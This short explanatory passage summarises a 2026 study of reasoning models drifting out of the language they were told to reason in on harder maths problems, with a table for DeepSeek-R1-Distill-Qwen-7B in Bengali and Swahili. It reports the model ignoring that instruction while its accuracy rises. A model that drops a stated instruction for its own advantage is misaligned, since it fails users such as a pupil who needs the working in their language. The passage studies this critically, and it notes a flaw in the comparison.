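Shafique and Marchisio (2026) found in *Hidden Language Consistency Phenomena in Reasoning LLMs* that whether a model switches to the wrong language can depend on the problem's difficulty. They told models to reason and answer in the language of each maths problem, and tested them at four difficulty levels, from school exercises to olympiad questions. The table shows how DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B's behaviour changed between the two lowest levels.

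| Language | Reasoning in the requested language, low → medium | Accuracy, low → medium |
|---|---|---|
| Bengali | 97.9% → 1.6% | 47.5% → 50.9% |
| Swahili | 89.9% → 1.9% | 4.5% → 35.7% |

Accuracy rose on the harder problems, although it would normally be expected to fall. Shafique and Marchisio suggest that the model solved more problems because it switched to a language it reasons better in. If so, the switch helps someone who needs only the final number, but it is a failure for a Swahili-speaking pupil who wants to read the working. However, the two difficulty levels contain different problems, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the language. A direct test would give the model the same Swahili problems twice, once requiring it to reason in Swahili and once letting it switch.
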